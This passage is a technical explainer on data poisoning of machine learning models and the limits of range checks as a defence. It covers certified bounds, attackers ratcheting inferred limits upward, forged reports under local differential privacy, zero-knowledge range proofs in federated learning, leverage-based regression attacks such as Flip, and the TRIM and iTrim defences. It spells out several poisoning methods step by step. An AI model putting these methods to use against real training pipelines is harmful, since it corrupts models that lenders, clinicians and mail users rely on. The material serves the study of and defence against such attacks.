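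However, the datasets also differ in how much the records of each class scatter. The class gap is 6.25 times the standard deviation of the scores in MNIST 1–7 but only 1.18 times in Enron. Comparing the datasets cannot separate the effect of scatter from the effect of the limits. Suya and colleagues state that their results show correlation, not causation, but they suspect a causal link and leave the question to future work.

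A further test on MNIST 1–7 came closer to isolating the effect of the limits. The researchers kept the same genuine images and widened the range in which the attacker could choose pixel values. The attack increased error by 2.2 points with a range of [0, 1], 3.1 with [0, 2] and 4.4 with [0, 3]. In another series of runs, the increases were 2.4 points with [0, 1], 3.6 with [0, 2] and 15.6 with [0, 10].

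The clean model and its 1.2% error stayed the same throughout, because changing the attacker's range does not change the genuine images. This experiment is the most direct evidence that a range limit alone reduces damage. It covers only one dataset, and the wider limits are hypothetical, since normalised images have no pixel values above 1.

The researchers also kept the pixel limits fixed and changed the data. They replaced up to 30% of the digits, choosing ones far from the boundary, with copies of digits close to it. The increase in error grew from 2.4 to 8.1 points. The same limits can therefore give much less protection when the genuine cases are harder to tell apart.

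Outlier filters shrink the permitted set further. On Enron, combining two of them made the ratio of the class gap to the set's size about eleven times larger, but the increase in error from poisoning fell only from 31.9 to 25.6 points. The gain may have been small because the scatter of the classes stayed the same. On MNIST 1–7, where the classes are well separated, the filters cut the increase from 7.7 points to 1.0, even with the amount of poison raised to 10%.

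A developer might take the limits from a small number of trusted records. Suya and colleagues simulated this with pictures of trucks and ships. A neural network turned each picture into a list of numbers, called features, and a linear classifier learned from those. The researchers set each feature's range from its lowest to its highest value in clean pictures. Attacks on the classifier tended to do less harm when the features came from deeper and better-trained networks, which separated the two classes more clearly. The link again rests on correlations across a handful of networks.

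The measure is harder to apply to classifiers that are neural networks throughout, because a box of permitted inputs becomes a complicated shape as it passes through the layers. In a preliminary comparison, the measure agreed with the damage when the networks had similar designs but not when their designs were very different.

### Certificates for a fixed permitted set

The attacks in these experiments give only a lower bound on the damage an attacker can do, because someone may invent a better attack. A certificate is a proven upper bound on the damage from any attack that follows stated rules. *Certified Defenses* introduced a way to compute one in 2017, and Suya and colleagues built on its ideas for their own bound.

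The difficulty is that an attacker can choose among an enormous number of poisoned datasets. If the permitted set is fixed, the search becomes much simpler. For any given model θ, the attacker can do no better than add copies of the single permitted record with the highest loss. The ceiling for that model is

U(θ) = L_genuine(θ) + ε · (highest loss of any record in C under θ)

Each model gives a valid ceiling on the loss, so the defender looks for the model with the lowest ceiling. The algorithm starts with some model, finds the permitted record with the highest loss, adjusts the model to reduce the total, and repeats. It keeps the lowest ceiling it has found. The records it collects form a strong attack, and if the damage from that attack is close to the ceiling, neither the attacker nor the defender can do much better. For loss functions like the hinge loss, the gap shrinks towards zero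 as the algorithm continues.

The ceiling applies to the loss on the training data. It extends to new cases only if the model performs about as well on them as on its genuine training records, which suitable training settings can ensure. The hinge loss is usually higher than the error rate, so the ceiling on errors may be well above the error rate that any attack achieves.

*Certified Defenses* tested the method with filters that were given the true average of each class and discarded records far from it. With poisoned records equal to 30% of the genuine ones (α = 23%), the strongest attack it found left the test error at no more than 4% on both MNIST 1–7 and Dogfish. On these two datasets, the computed ceiling on the loss was almost equal to the damage from that attack. The gap was large for the Enron and IMDB texts, and 3% poison almost doubled the error on IMDB.

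Developers don't know the true class averages, and a plain range check permits far more than these filters. Suya and colleagues computed approximate ceilings on the error of SVMs protected only by range limits, with 3% poison. The ceiling was 20.1% for MNIST 1–7, where the best known attack reached 3.6%, and 34.9% for Dogfish, where the best known attack reached 8.7%. They suspect that the true worst case is well below these ceilings, but nobody has proved it.

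The limits must also stay fixed when the attacker adds records. *Certified Defenses* repeated its test with filters that calculated the class averages from the poisoned data. With up to 5% poison, it still found MNIST 1–7 and Dogfish resistant. At 30%, an attack on MNIST 1–7 raised the test error by more than 35 points. The attack put almost all the poisoned records in one place, which pulled the average towards them and made the filter accept records far outside the original permitted set.

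These certificates concern average performance. The lender may accept an error rate of 4%, but an attacker could still change the decision about one particular applicant without exceeding that rate.

### Exact certificates for small models

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) removes the gap between the ceiling and the best attack, but its method requires a lot of computation. The method writes the attacker's changes, every training step and the final test as one large mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem that contains both ordinary numbers and yes-or-no decisions. A solver can in principle find the best solution to such a problem with certainty. That solution is the most damaging attack possible, so the damage it causes is the exact ceiling.

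In the most general version of the problem, the attacker can replace up to n genuine records with any others from a bounded range. For each record x, the program contains a switch s, which is 0 if the record stays and 1 if the attacker replaces it. The new record x′ has to satisfy

x(1 − s) + L·s ≤ x′ ≤ x(1 − s) + U·s

Here L and U are the lower and upper limits for each input. If the switch s is 0, both sides equal x, so the input doesn't change. If s is 1, x′ can take any value from L to U, which is the range that a range check permits. The switches can add up to at most n. Without the limits, the problem would have no bound. Wide limits make the solver's estimates looser throughout training, so narrow ranges also help the solver finish sooner.

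The solver tracks the best attack found so far and a proven upper bound on the damage any attack can do, and it stops when the two meet. If time runs out first, the bound is still valid but may be higher than necessary. The approach can also handle backdoors and attacks on chosen predictions, but the experiments cover only attacks on overall accuracy.

Sosnin and colleagues tested models with a single linear layer and gave the solver one hour for each problem:

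- **Iris** has 80 training records of flowers with four measurements each. The attacker could replace eight of them with arbitrary records inside the limits. The researchers used this case to compare ways of speeding up the solver.
- **Diabetes** has 320 records with ten inputs, and the model predicts the progress of the disease. The attacker could change 50 labels by up to 0.5. The best attack made the training loss swing up and down and kept the model from settling.
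- **Halfmoons** has 100 artificial records in two classes. The attacker could flip labels. The solver proved that it had found the worst attack only for up to five flipped labels, and for six or more it gave a ceiling that might be too high.

Earlier approximate methods gave a guaranteed accuracy of 0% in all of these settings. The new ceilings are therefore an improvement for small models, but only the Iris experiment lets the attacker choose input values freely, which is what a range check is meant to restrict.

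The guarantee also requires fixed initial parameters and a fixed order of training records, with each replacement in the same position as the original. A developer who retrains with a different random seed needs a new certificate. The lender's table of 1,000 loans is already about three times as large as the biggest dataset in these experiments.

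## Setting the limits and enforcing them on hidden values

Caps and certificates of this kind hold only if the limits are fairly tight and the attacker cannot move them. A developer can take limits from physical or legal facts, from a sample of trusted records, or from the incoming data.

### Where limits come from

Physical and legal facts give the most secure limits because no training record can change them. A day has 24 hours, a pixel stored in one byte lies between 0 and 255, and in many countries a person must be at least 18 to sign a loan contract. However, few fields have such limits, and the limits are often loose. No law caps a borrower's income, so the lender's limit of 500,000 is a business decision.

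The lender could instead ask its staff to verify 999 old loans against payslips, and take the lowest and highest incomes among them as limits. Suya and colleagues set limits for their picture features in much the same way. Such limits are usually tighter, but they exclude some genuine newcomers. If all genuine incomes come from the same distribution and no two are equal, the next borrower is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000 incomes. The chance of a new highest income is therefore 1 in 1,000, and so is the chance of a new lowest one. With n trusted records,

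chance that a genuine value falls outside the limits = 2/(n + 1)

For 999 records, this is 0.2%. The real figure will be higher if incomes have risen since the lender collected the sample.

Setting limits takes the least work when a program derives them from the data received so far, usually with some margin. However, an attacker who supplied some of that data has helped set the limits.

### How an attacker can widen an inferred limit

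Suppose the lender retrains its model every month and each time sets the income limit 10% above the highest income it has accepted. The limit starts at 500,000. An attacker submits one application with an income of exactly 500,000, which passes, and the next limit is 550,000. The attacker then submits 550,000, and the limit rises to 605,000. After k rounds, the limit is

b_k = b_0 · 1.1^k

where b_0 is the limit at the start. Eight rounds multiply it by 2.14, to about 1,072,000. The attacker has needed only eight records, and each of them obeyed the limit in force at the time. If forged records later make up 5% of the table, they can raise the average income by about 51,300 instead of 22,750.

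A smaller margin only slows the attack. With a margin of 1%, the limit doubles after 70 rounds, or ten weeks if the system retrains daily. With no margin, the limit cannot rise, and the lender will reject more and more genuine applicants as wages grow.

In *ANTIDOTE* (2009), Rubinstein and colleagues studied this kind of attack on a detector of unusual traffic in large computer networks. The detector regularly relearned what normal traffic looked like. The attacker added a little extra traffic in the first training period and slightly more in each one after, until the detector accepted volumes it would once have flagged. The researchers called this a "Boiling Frog" attack and proposed a detector based on statistics that are less sensitive to extreme values.

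*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) analyses how far such an attack can go against a detector that keeps updating the centre of its normal data. An attacker under no outside constraints could move the centre effectively. There was a strict upper bound on how far the attacker could move it if they controlled only a limited part of the traffic, or if the operator stopped accepting updates once too many genuine inputs raised false alarms.

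The lender could base the limit on the 99th percentile of accepted incomes instead of the maximum. An attacker with less than 1% of the records could then never push that percentile above the highest genuine income, although the new limit might exclude a few genuine high earners. The lender could also set an absolute ceiling that retraining cannot raise, and require a person to approve each increase in the limit. That person should compare the new limit with the original one, because each 10% step looks harmless on its own.

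### The cost of tight limits

Tight limits reject genuine records, and the share rejected grows with the number of features. Suppose a table has 100 independent features and each limit excludes 0.1% of genuine values. The chance that a genuine record passes every check is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%, so about 9.5% of genuine records fail.

Limits taken from the lowest and highest values in 1,999 trusted records would produce this error rate, since 2/2,000 is 0.1%. Reducing the total loss to 1% would require each feature's limits to exclude only about 0.01% of genuine values, which would take about 20,000 trusted records. The loss is smaller if the features are related, because the same unusual records then tend to fail several checks.

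Losing genuine records also raises the poisoning share. If the limits remove 95 of 1,000 genuine records but none of 30 forged ones, α rises from 2.9% to 3.2%. In the lender's table, the excluded people would be the oldest applicants and those with the highest incomes, so the model would later have to assess similar applicants without having trained on any.

### Rejecting, clipping or blanking

A validator that finds a forbidden value can reject the record, clip the value to the nearest limit, or blank it. Suppose 950 genuine borrowers earn 45,000 on average, and an attacker adds 50 records with an income of 42,000,000 and the false label "yes". The responses have these effects:

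| Response | Average income afterwards | False labels left | Effect on a genuine very high earner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the record | 45,000 | 0 | The record is lost |
| Clip the income to 500,000 | 67,750 | 50 | The record stays, with too low an income |
| Blank the income and fill in the average | 45,000 | 50 | The record stays, without the true income |

Clipping helps the attacker most. It changes every income above the limit to 500,000, the allowed value that raises the average most, so an attacker who does not know the limit does as much damage as one who does. Blanking a value leaves the record's false label in place, and the field can serve as a trigger if it stays blank.

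Rejecting a forged record removes it entirely, but an insider can misuse rejection to delete genuine records. For example, an employee can add three zeros to the incomes of certain borrowers who repaid, so that the validator rejects their records. The remaining data will then make borrowers look less reliable than they are. The lender can detect this by logging each rejection and comparing the rejected records by source and label.

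The choice between rejection and blanking therefore depends on who supplies the data. In the table with 100 features, rejection would discard 9.5% of the genuine records, while blanking would remove only 0.1% of the values, which is a good reason to blank faulty readings from the developer's own sensors. Rejection is safer for records from strangers, who also supply the label.

### Local differential privacy and forged reports

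All these responses require the collector to read the value, which some systems deliberately prevent. Under local differential privacy, each person's device adds random noise to a value before sending it, so the collector receives only a noisy report. The collector can still estimate averages because the noise cancels out over many people. Google has used this method to gather statistics on homepages in Chrome, and Microsoft has used it to study how people use applications in Windows 10.

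The privacy parameter ε (a different quantity from the poisoning ratio in the previous section) controls the amount of noise. For any two possible inputs x_1 and x_2 and any report t, the device must satisfy

P(report t, given x_1) ≤ e^ε · P(report t, given x_2)

With ε = 1, no report can be more than 2.72 times as likely under one input as under another. A smaller ε means more noise and better privacy.

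Stochastic rounding is a common way to estimate an average under this rule. The device first converts the value to a number x between −1 and 1. It then reports either −1 or 1 and nothing in between, with

P(report 1) = q + (p − q)(1 + x)/2, where p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and q = 1 − p

For ε = 1, p is 0.731 and q is 0.269. A person with x = 1 reports 1 with probability 73.1%, and a person with x = 0 reports 1 or −1 with equal probability. The noise pulls the average report towards 0, so the collector corrects for it by dividing each report by p − q = 0.462. Each report then counts as 2.16 or −2.16, and the average of many reports from people with x = 1 is close to the true value, 1.

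An attacker can now forge either the input or the report. Entering x = 1 and letting the software add its noise contributes 1 on average, while bypassing the software and sending the report 1 directly contributes 2.16 every time. A range check on the report cannot help, because −1 and 1 are the only permitted reports and honest people send both.

For the lender's incomes, x = −1 stands for 0 and x = 1 for 500,000. A forged report of 1 then counts as an income of about 791,000, well above the 500,000 limit. If 5% of the participants are fake and genuine incomes average 45,000, forged inputs can raise the expected average by 22,750, the same as under an ordinary range check, while forged reports can raise it by about 37,300. The gap widens as privacy improves, and at ε = 0.1 a forged report of 1 counts as x = 20.

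Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grained Poisoning Attack to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Mean and Variance*, compared the two ways of cheating. Their attacker wants the collector's estimates of the mean and variance to match values the attacker has chosen. Half of the participants report their value and the other half report its square, so that the collector can estimate both. The attacker guesses the genuine totals from published statistics or a few compromised users, then calculates how many fake participants should report 1 and how many should report −1.

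The researchers tested the attack on taxi mileages, American incomes and pensions in San Francisco, with ε = 1 and about one fake user for every ten genuine ones. On the taxi data, the mean squared distance from the target mean was about 30% lower with forged reports than with forged inputs. At best, forged reports brought the estimated mean within 0.22% of the target, compared with 0.58% for forged inputs. For the variance, the largest improvement cut the error from 17% to 3.7%. With that many fake users, forged inputs could not reach some targets. These figures measure how precisely the attacker hits a target mean or variance, not the effect on trained models.

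Earlier studies had found that stronger privacy makes poisoning easier, whereas Li and colleagues found that it makes their attack harder. The results are compatible because the attackers have different goals. Stronger privacy (a smaller ε) helps an attacker who wants to push an average as far as possible, because each forged report has more influence, but it hinders one who wants to hit an exact value, because the noise in the genuine reports makes the final estimate less predictable.

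Forged reports can do even more harm when the collector processes them further. In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Range Query Protocols*, Liao, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied systems that estimate how many people fall within a given range, such as an age group or an area on a map. These systems adjust the noisy estimates so that no share is negative and all shares add up to one. The adjustment amplified the attack, and a fake user had five to ten times the influence of a normal one.

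Liao and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the protocol and sends reports in exactly the expected format. They quote prices of about $0.30 for a fake Facebook or X account and $0.03 for a phone-verified Google account. At $0.03 each, enough fake accounts to make up 10% of the participants in a survey with 100,000 genuine users would cost about $333.

### Countermeasures against forged reports

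The clustering defence of Li and colleagues draws many random subsets of users, estimates the average for each, and sorts the estimates into two clusters. It keeps the larger cluster, assuming that most subsets contain mostly genuine users. On the taxi data, this worked best when there were few fake users and their target was far from the true value. With badly chosen subset sizes, the defence made the estimates worse.

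A more recent proposal, *PEEL* (Shuai, Dong and colleagues, 2025), checks the structure of the reports. It converts each noisy report into a list with at most one non-zero entry, rescales it, and compresses it with a fixed projection. The receiver can rebuild an untouched report exactly, but tampering leaves a discrepancy. Shuai and colleagues report better detection than four existing defences, with less work for the device. The method covers forged reports and altered noise rules, but not forged inputs.

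Such a check probably cannot catch every forged report. Under stochastic rounding, an attacker who chooses to report 1 and encodes it correctly sends exactly what many honest people send, so no test of the record alone can distinguish the forged report from an honest one. The same was true of the loan record whose label somebody had changed. The method looks better suited to detecting tampering that damages the encoding.

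If each device had to prove that it had added its noise correctly, an attacker could forge only the input, not the final report. Cryptographers have built such proofs for estimates of how often people choose each category, but Li and colleagues note that these proofs do not carry over to the mechanisms for estimating means and variances. Trusted hardware in the device is another option, at additional cost.

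### Proving that a hidden value is in range

Other systems hide values by encrypting them or splitting them into pieces, and add no noise that an attacker could exploit. The contributor then attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that the hidden value lies within the limits without revealing anything else about it.

Prio, which Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh presented in 2017, collects totals from many people with the help of two or more servers. It can also fit a linear regression, which needs only sums of the values and of their products, so in that case the hidden object is a training record. For an age of 34 and limits of 18 and 100, a proof could work as follows:

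1. The contributor splits 34 into random shares, one for each server. The shares add up to 34 in modular arithmetic, which starts again from zero at a fixed prime number. With the prime 1,009, the shares could be 700 and 343, since 1,043 − 1,009 = 34. Either share alone is just a random number.
2. The contributor writes 34 − 18 = 16 and 100 − 34 = 66 as binary numbers of seven digits and splits every digit into shares as well. For an age of 17 or 101, one of the differences would be −1, which is the same as 1,008 in this arithmetic and too large for seven binary digits.
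3. The servers must confirm that the digits add up to the two differences and that each digit b is 0 or 1, which means that b · (b − 1) = 0. Each server can do the additions on its own shares. The 14 multiplications are harder because they combine shares that different servers hold.
4. The contributor therefore constructs two polynomials, f and g, that pass through the two factors of each multiplication. The product h = f · g then contains all 14 results, and the contributor sends the servers shares of h.
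5. The servers pick a random number r and use their shares to check that f(r) · g(r) = h(r) and that all 14 results are zero.

If the contributor lied about a product, the two sides of the last equation agree for at most 2 × 14 − 2 = 26 values of r. With the prime 1,009, the lie would succeed in up to 2.6% of cases, but with a prime of 56 binary digits, the chance is below one in a quadrillion. The check is reliable only if all the servers follow the procedure, but the value stays secret if at least one does.

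Many companies run only one server. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) adapts the proof to a single server in federated learning by having the participants check one another. They check model updates rather than records, because the participants keep their records private.

Each participant splits its update and the proof among all the others, so that a small group of them cannot reconstruct either. The server combines their answers with an error-correcting code, so a limited number of false answers cannot change the result. The method still works when a little under a third of the participants are malicious. It can test any rule made up of additions and multiplications, including limits on each value.

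Roy Chowdhury and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits with 100 participants, 10% of them malicious. Each round took 2.4 seconds, and the classifier reached the same accuracy as without poisoning. The running time grows in proportion to the length of the update and to the square of the number of participants, so ten times as many participants would take roughly a hundred times as long.

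Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025), in *Armadillo*, reduce this cost. Their system also checks model updates. To prove that a value x lies between −B and B, a participant first sends a commitment, a number that hides x but prevents the participant from changing it later. The participant then finds three whole numbers a_1, a_2 and a_3 such that

4x² + a_1² + a_2² + a_3² = 4B² + 1

A theorem by Legendre guarantees that such numbers exist whenever x is a whole number within the limits. For B = 6 and x = 5, the right side is 145, which equals 100 + 6² + 3² + 0². For x = 7, the first term alone is 196, so the three squares would have to add up to −51, which is impossible.

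The participant proves that the equation holds for the committed numbers without revealing them. Another proof shows that all the numbers are small. Without it, a sum of large squares could equal −51 in modular arithmetic. The server drops every participant whose proof fails, and a committee of participants helps it decrypt the sum of the remaining updates, but not any individual update.

The same equation would work for one field of a training record. An age between 18 and 100, for instance, differs from 59 by at most 41, so x would be the age minus 59 and B would be 41.

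Ma and colleagues measured these costs on an Apple M4 processor:

| Values in the update | Time for one participant's proofs | Data sent by one participant | Extra server time per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 1,000 | about 1 second | 166 KB | 3 milliseconds |
| about 16,000 | about 15 seconds | 660 KB | 15 milliseconds |

Armadillo needs three exchanges of messages per round of training, however many participants there are. The closest earlier system, ACORN-robust, needs between 9 and 13 with 1,000 participants, depending on how many are malicious. ACORN-robust's proofs take less time, but its extra exchanges add delay because the server has to wait for slow phones and laptops at each one. Armadillo is meant for small models and treats large language models as out of scope.

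A limit on each value of an update caps an attacker's influence, just as a limit on age or income does, because the server averages the updates. In the tests of Armadillo, each value had to lie between −6 and 6. If 5% of the participants are malicious and the honest values average zero, the attackers can move a value in the combined update by at most 0.05 × 6 = 0.3. However, they can repeat this in every round, so the total shift may become large over a long training run. The proof also does not check the records behind an update. A participant can train on absurd incomes or false labels, and the update will pass if its values are small enough.

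*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) uses similar proofs for a different purpose, to protect participants against a dishonest server. The server reads all the updates, removes outliers, and proves to the participants that it followed the published filtering rule. This does not hide the participants' updates from the server.

A range proof shows only that a value is within the permitted range, so a false value can still pass. An applicant who earns 42,000 can produce a valid proof for an income of 90,000. If the lender could read the figure, it could check it against a payslip. If the income is hidden, the lender would need proof that the figure came from an employer or a tax office, and Li and colleagues describe authenticating data from unidentified sources as an open problem.

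## Attacks on overall accuracy with every value in range

An attacker can lower a model's overall accuracy using only permitted values. Some permitted records do far more damage than others, and fitting a straight line to points shows why.

### Leverage

Suppose 95% of the training records lie evenly along the line y = x, for x from 0 to 10, and the range check allows values from 0 to 10 for both x and y. The training program uses least squares, so it picks the line with the smallest average squared vertical distance to the points. Without poison, it finds y = x, which has a slope of 1.

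The attacker places the other 5% of the records at (10, 0). The slope of a least-squares line is

slope = (mean of xy − mean of x · mean of y) / (mean of x² − (mean of x)²)

With the poison, x averages 5.25, y averages 4.75, xy averages 31.667 and x² averages 36.667, so

slope = (31.667 − 5.25 × 4.75) / (36.667 − 5.25²) = 6.73 / 9.10 = 0.74

The fitted line is now y = 0.87 + 0.74x. At x = 10 it predicts 8.26 instead of 10.

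If the attacker puts the same number of records at (5, 0), the line moves down by 0.25 and its slope stays at 1. The average squared error on the genuine records is then 0.06, compared with 0.76 for the poison at (10, 0).

Part of this difference arises because (10, 0) lies 10 units below the true line and (5, 0) only 5. But poison at (10, 5), which also lies 5 units below, still cuts the slope to 0.87. A point near the edge of the x-range pulls harder on the line than one in the middle, and statisticians call this pull leverage. If a share α of the records sits at x_p and the attacker lowers their y-values by one unit, the fitted line at x_p falls by

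α · (1 + (x_p − x̄)² / s²)

where x̄ and s² are the mean and variance of all the x-values, including the poisoned ones. For α = 5%, the line falls by 0.05 at x = 5 and by 0.174 at x = 10. Moving the poison from (10, 10) to (10, 0) therefore lowers the line at that end by 10 × 0.174 = 1.74, which is the drop from 10 to 8.26.

The range check still helps. If it allowed x-values up to 100, placing the same 5% of records at (100, 0) would lower the slope to −0.03 and erase the relationship between x and y. If it set no limits on y, the attacker could produce any slope.

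### Searching for the most damaging permitted records

With hundreds of inputs, an attacker has to search for the best positions by computer. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, write the attacker's problem as two nested optimisations:

choose poisoned records D_p in C to maximise error(θ_p) on genuine records,

where θ_p minimises the training loss on the genuine records and D_p together

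The outer problem is the attacker's and the inner one is ordinary training. The search is difficult because every change to a poisoned record also changes the model that training produces. Jagielski and colleagues scale all values to between 0 and 1 and proceed as follows:

1. Copy some genuine records at random and reverse their responses (their numerical labels). A response of 0.2 becomes 0.8, or goes all the way to 1.
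2. Train the model on the genuine and poisoned records together.
3. Calculate how the error on genuine records would change if one poisoned record moved slightly, and move it in the direction that raises the error most.
4. If the move takes a value out of range, put it back at the nearest limit, so that 1.07 becomes 1. This step is called projection.
5. Retrain the model, go on to the next poisoned record, and repeat until the error stops rising.

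The third step requires the rate at which the trained parameters change as the record moves. The gradient of the loss is zero at the end of training and must be zero again after the model is retrained with the moved record, which gives a set of linear equations for the rate. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) point out in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* that the time needed to solve these equations grows with the cube of the number of parameters, which rules out the method for deep neural networks.

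In the projection step, the attacker applies the developer's range limits before sending anything, so all of the poison passes the range check.

### Results on medical doses, loans and house prices

Jagielski and colleagues attacked four kinds of linear regression on three datasets. The models predicted the dose of the blood thinner warfarin a patient needs, the interest rate of a loan on the Lending Club platform, and the sale price of a house. The researchers used 1,400 records from each dataset, a third of them for training, and tested poisoning shares from 4% to 20%.

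The table shows the mean squared error of LASSO, a linear regression that penalises large weights. It compares an older attack, adapted from classification, with the strongest attack the paper lists for each dataset. The strongest attacks adjust the responses as well as the inputs.

| Dataset | Attack | 12% poison | 16% poison | 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | adapted from classification | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
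| Loans | strongest | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| Houses | adapted from classification | 0.034 | 0.047 | 0.054 |
| Houses | strongest | 0.369 | 0.369 | 0.369 |

Prices are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so an error of 0.369 means a typical prediction is off by about 0.61, more than half the price range. In the worst case across all experiments, the attack multiplied the clean model's error by 155.7.

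The attack harmed the loan models less, although their error was already high beforehand. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that when genuine records lie close to a line, poisoned records can lie further from it and so do more harm. This fits the differences between datasets that Suya and colleagues found for classifiers.

A much simpler attack often came close to matching the full search. It draws random records with the same averages and correlations as the genuine data, rounds every input to 0 or 1, and gives each record whichever response, 0 or 1, the current model predicts worst. On the house data this took about a tenth of a second, compared with more than five minutes for the full search. It works because the most harmful records tend to lie in the corners of the permitted range, as expected from their leverage.

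However, these experiments may overstate how much would get past a complete validator. Many of the inputs are one-hot entries, and the published attack keeps each entry between 0 and 1 but does not require the entries for one category to sum to 1. A structural check might therefore have rejected some of the poisoned records.

With 20% poison, LASSO's predicted warfarin dose changed by at least 93% for three quarters of the patients, by at least 139% for half, and by at least 359% for a tenth. With 8% poison, it still changed by about 75% or more for half of the patients.

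A fifth of the training data is a lot for one attacker to control. Müller and colleagues added a more realistic 2% poison, because the 59 contributors to the full warfarin dataset each supplied 1.7% of it on average. The median error of seven kinds of model rose by 29%, and about 21% fewer patients would have received an acceptable dose (within 20% of the correct one).

The Flip attack needs no knowledge of the model. It takes records from a similar dataset, selects those whose response is closest to one end of the permitted range, and moves that response to the opposite end. The inputs are unchanged, so these records also pass any structural rule on one-hot codes. Across 26 datasets, a poisoning rate of 4% roughly doubled the mean squared error of most models.

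Flip also works on neural networks and other models that can fit curves. The simple corner attack hardly affected these models. With 10% poison, it raised the error of one neural network only from 0.051 to 0.055. Genuine records are rare in the corners, so a flexible model can fit the poison there and remain accurate elsewhere. Flip places false responses among genuine records, where the model cannot fit both.

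### Removing the records that fit worst

Jagielski and colleagues also propose a defence, called TRIM, which combines training with the removal of suspicious records. The defender first estimates how many of the records are genuine; call this number n. TRIM then works in four steps:

1. Pick n records at random and fit the model to them.
2. Measure how far every record in the full training set lies from the model's prediction.
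3. Keep the n records with the smallest errors and fit the model again.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the loss stops falling.

In the earlier example, fitting a random 95% of the records gives roughly the same line as before, y = 0.87 + 0.74x. The poisoned records at (10, 0) lie 8.26 units from this line, and no genuine record lies more than 1.74 units from it. TRIM therefore drops all the poisoned records in the first round, and the next fit restores the slope to 1. A poisoned record can stay in the training set only if it lies close to the fitted line, where it does little harm.

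In the experiments, the error with TRIM was at most 1% higher than the clean model's error. TRIM took 0.02 seconds on the house data. For ordinary least squares with one poisoned record for every five genuine ones, the best possible choice of n records is guaranteed to give an average squared error of at most 1.25 times the clean error on at least 80% of the genuine records. This guarantee covers any attack, but TRIM may not find the best choice.

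Older methods did much worse. Huber regression, which gives less weight to large errors, more than tripled the damage in one test on house prices. Yet Müller and colleagues found that Flip raised Huber regression's average error on the warfarin data only from 8.40 to 8.46. Leverage probably explains the difference. Points in the corners can pull the line so close to themselves that their errors are no longer large, whereas Flip uses ordinary inputs.

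TRIM's main weakness is that it must be told how many records are poisoned. Jagielski and colleagues gave it the true number, which a real defender would not know. Müller and colleagues poisoned the same three datasets at 4% and ran TRIM with estimates from 0% to 10%. Estimates that were too low left poison in the data, and estimates that were too high removed useful genuine records. Both increased the model's error on new cases.

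Their improved version, iTrim, runs TRIM with a series of increasing estimates and measures the loss on the remaining records each time. The loss drops steeply as long as each increase removes more poison, and then levels off. iTrim stops at the first estimate where the loss barely changes. On the warfarin data with 2% poison, it reduced the median error from 11.07 to 8.51, compared with 8.49 without poison. Cleaning one dataset took 1.6 minutes on average.

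This depends on a clear bend in the loss. Flip produces one because its false responses are as far as possible from the true ones. An attacker who chose less extreme responses would do less harm per record but might make the bend less clear.

### How much damage a range limit prevents

The experiments so far show what attackers can do within a range, but not how much more they could do without one. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, provide a comparison. They avoid the nested optimisation by first choosing the bad model that the attacker wants, with weights w, and then looking for poison that leads training to it. Training settles where the average gradient is zero, so the poisoned records have to cancel the gradient of the genuine ones:

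g_genuine(w) + ε · g_poison(w) = 0

Let ε be the ratio of poisoned to genuine records. In least-squares regression without range limits, a single record can have an arbitrarily large gradient, so an attacker can produce any line with any ε above zero. In a test with artificial data, the attack reached its target line at every ε tested, but the poisoned points lay further from the genuine ones when ε was smaller. A range check excludes the most distant points, so the attacker needs more poisoned records to reach the same line.

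Classifiers offer some resistance even without a range check. For logistic regression, let t be the target model's score for a poisoned record, counted as positive if it agrees with the record's label. Measured along the target weights, the record's gradient is

−t / (1 + e^t)

which never falls below −0.28, however extreme the record's values are. If the genuine records have an average gradient of 0.028 in the same direction, the attacker needs at least 0.028/0.28 = 0.1 poisoned records for each genuine one. Below that ratio, no poison can produce the target model. A range limit can only raise this minimum.

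Lu and colleagues tested the attack on the MNIST digits, first with unlimited pixel values and then with the values clipped to the range of the clean images. They also applied Sever, an outlier filter that removes records with unusual gradients. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost. The convolutional network is a neural network designed for images.

| Model | Poisoned per 100 genuine records | Unlimited | Clipped | Unlimited, with Sever | Clipped, with Sever |
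|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3 | 22.8 | 11.3 | 12.8 | 9.7 |
| Logistic regression | 10 | 63.8 | 26.8 | 59.8 | 25.5 |
| Simple neural network | 3 | 6.1 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Simple neural network | 10 | 9.8 | 5.1 | 7.7 | 4.5 |
| Convolutional network | 3 | 9.6 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Convolutional network | 10 | 20.1 | 12.5 | 16.6 | 11.3 |

Clipping prevented between 38% and 58% of the damage in these tests. It also made the remaining poison harder to filter out. With 3 poisoned records per 100, Sever restored 10 points of accuracy to logistic regression when the poisoned values were unlimited, but only 1.6 points when they were clipped. A range check and an outlier filter stop some of the same records, so using both helps less than the sum of their separate benefits.

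The true benefit of the limit may be smaller. Lu and colleagues call the records the attack's "clipped output", which suggests that they applied the limit after the search. An attacker who clips the records at every step of the search could probably find more harmful ones within the range. But the attack assumes detailed knowledge of the model and access to the clean training data, which few real attackers have.

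### Emails and programs that are always valid

For some kinds of data, almost any record is permitted. Any sequence of words can be an email, for example. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues used this to attack SpamBayes, a public spam filter that learns from the words in past messages. As Jagielski and colleagues describe this dictionary attack, the attacker can send a single spam email that contains every word in the dictionary.

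An attacker can send emails that contain a whole dictionary of ordinary words. Once a spam filter has been trained on such an email labelled as spam, it treats each of those words as slightly more typical of spam. With enough of these emails, the filter starts to block legitimate mail. The emails pass every format check. The developer could limit the number of different words per email, but the attacker could then spread the dictionary over several emails.

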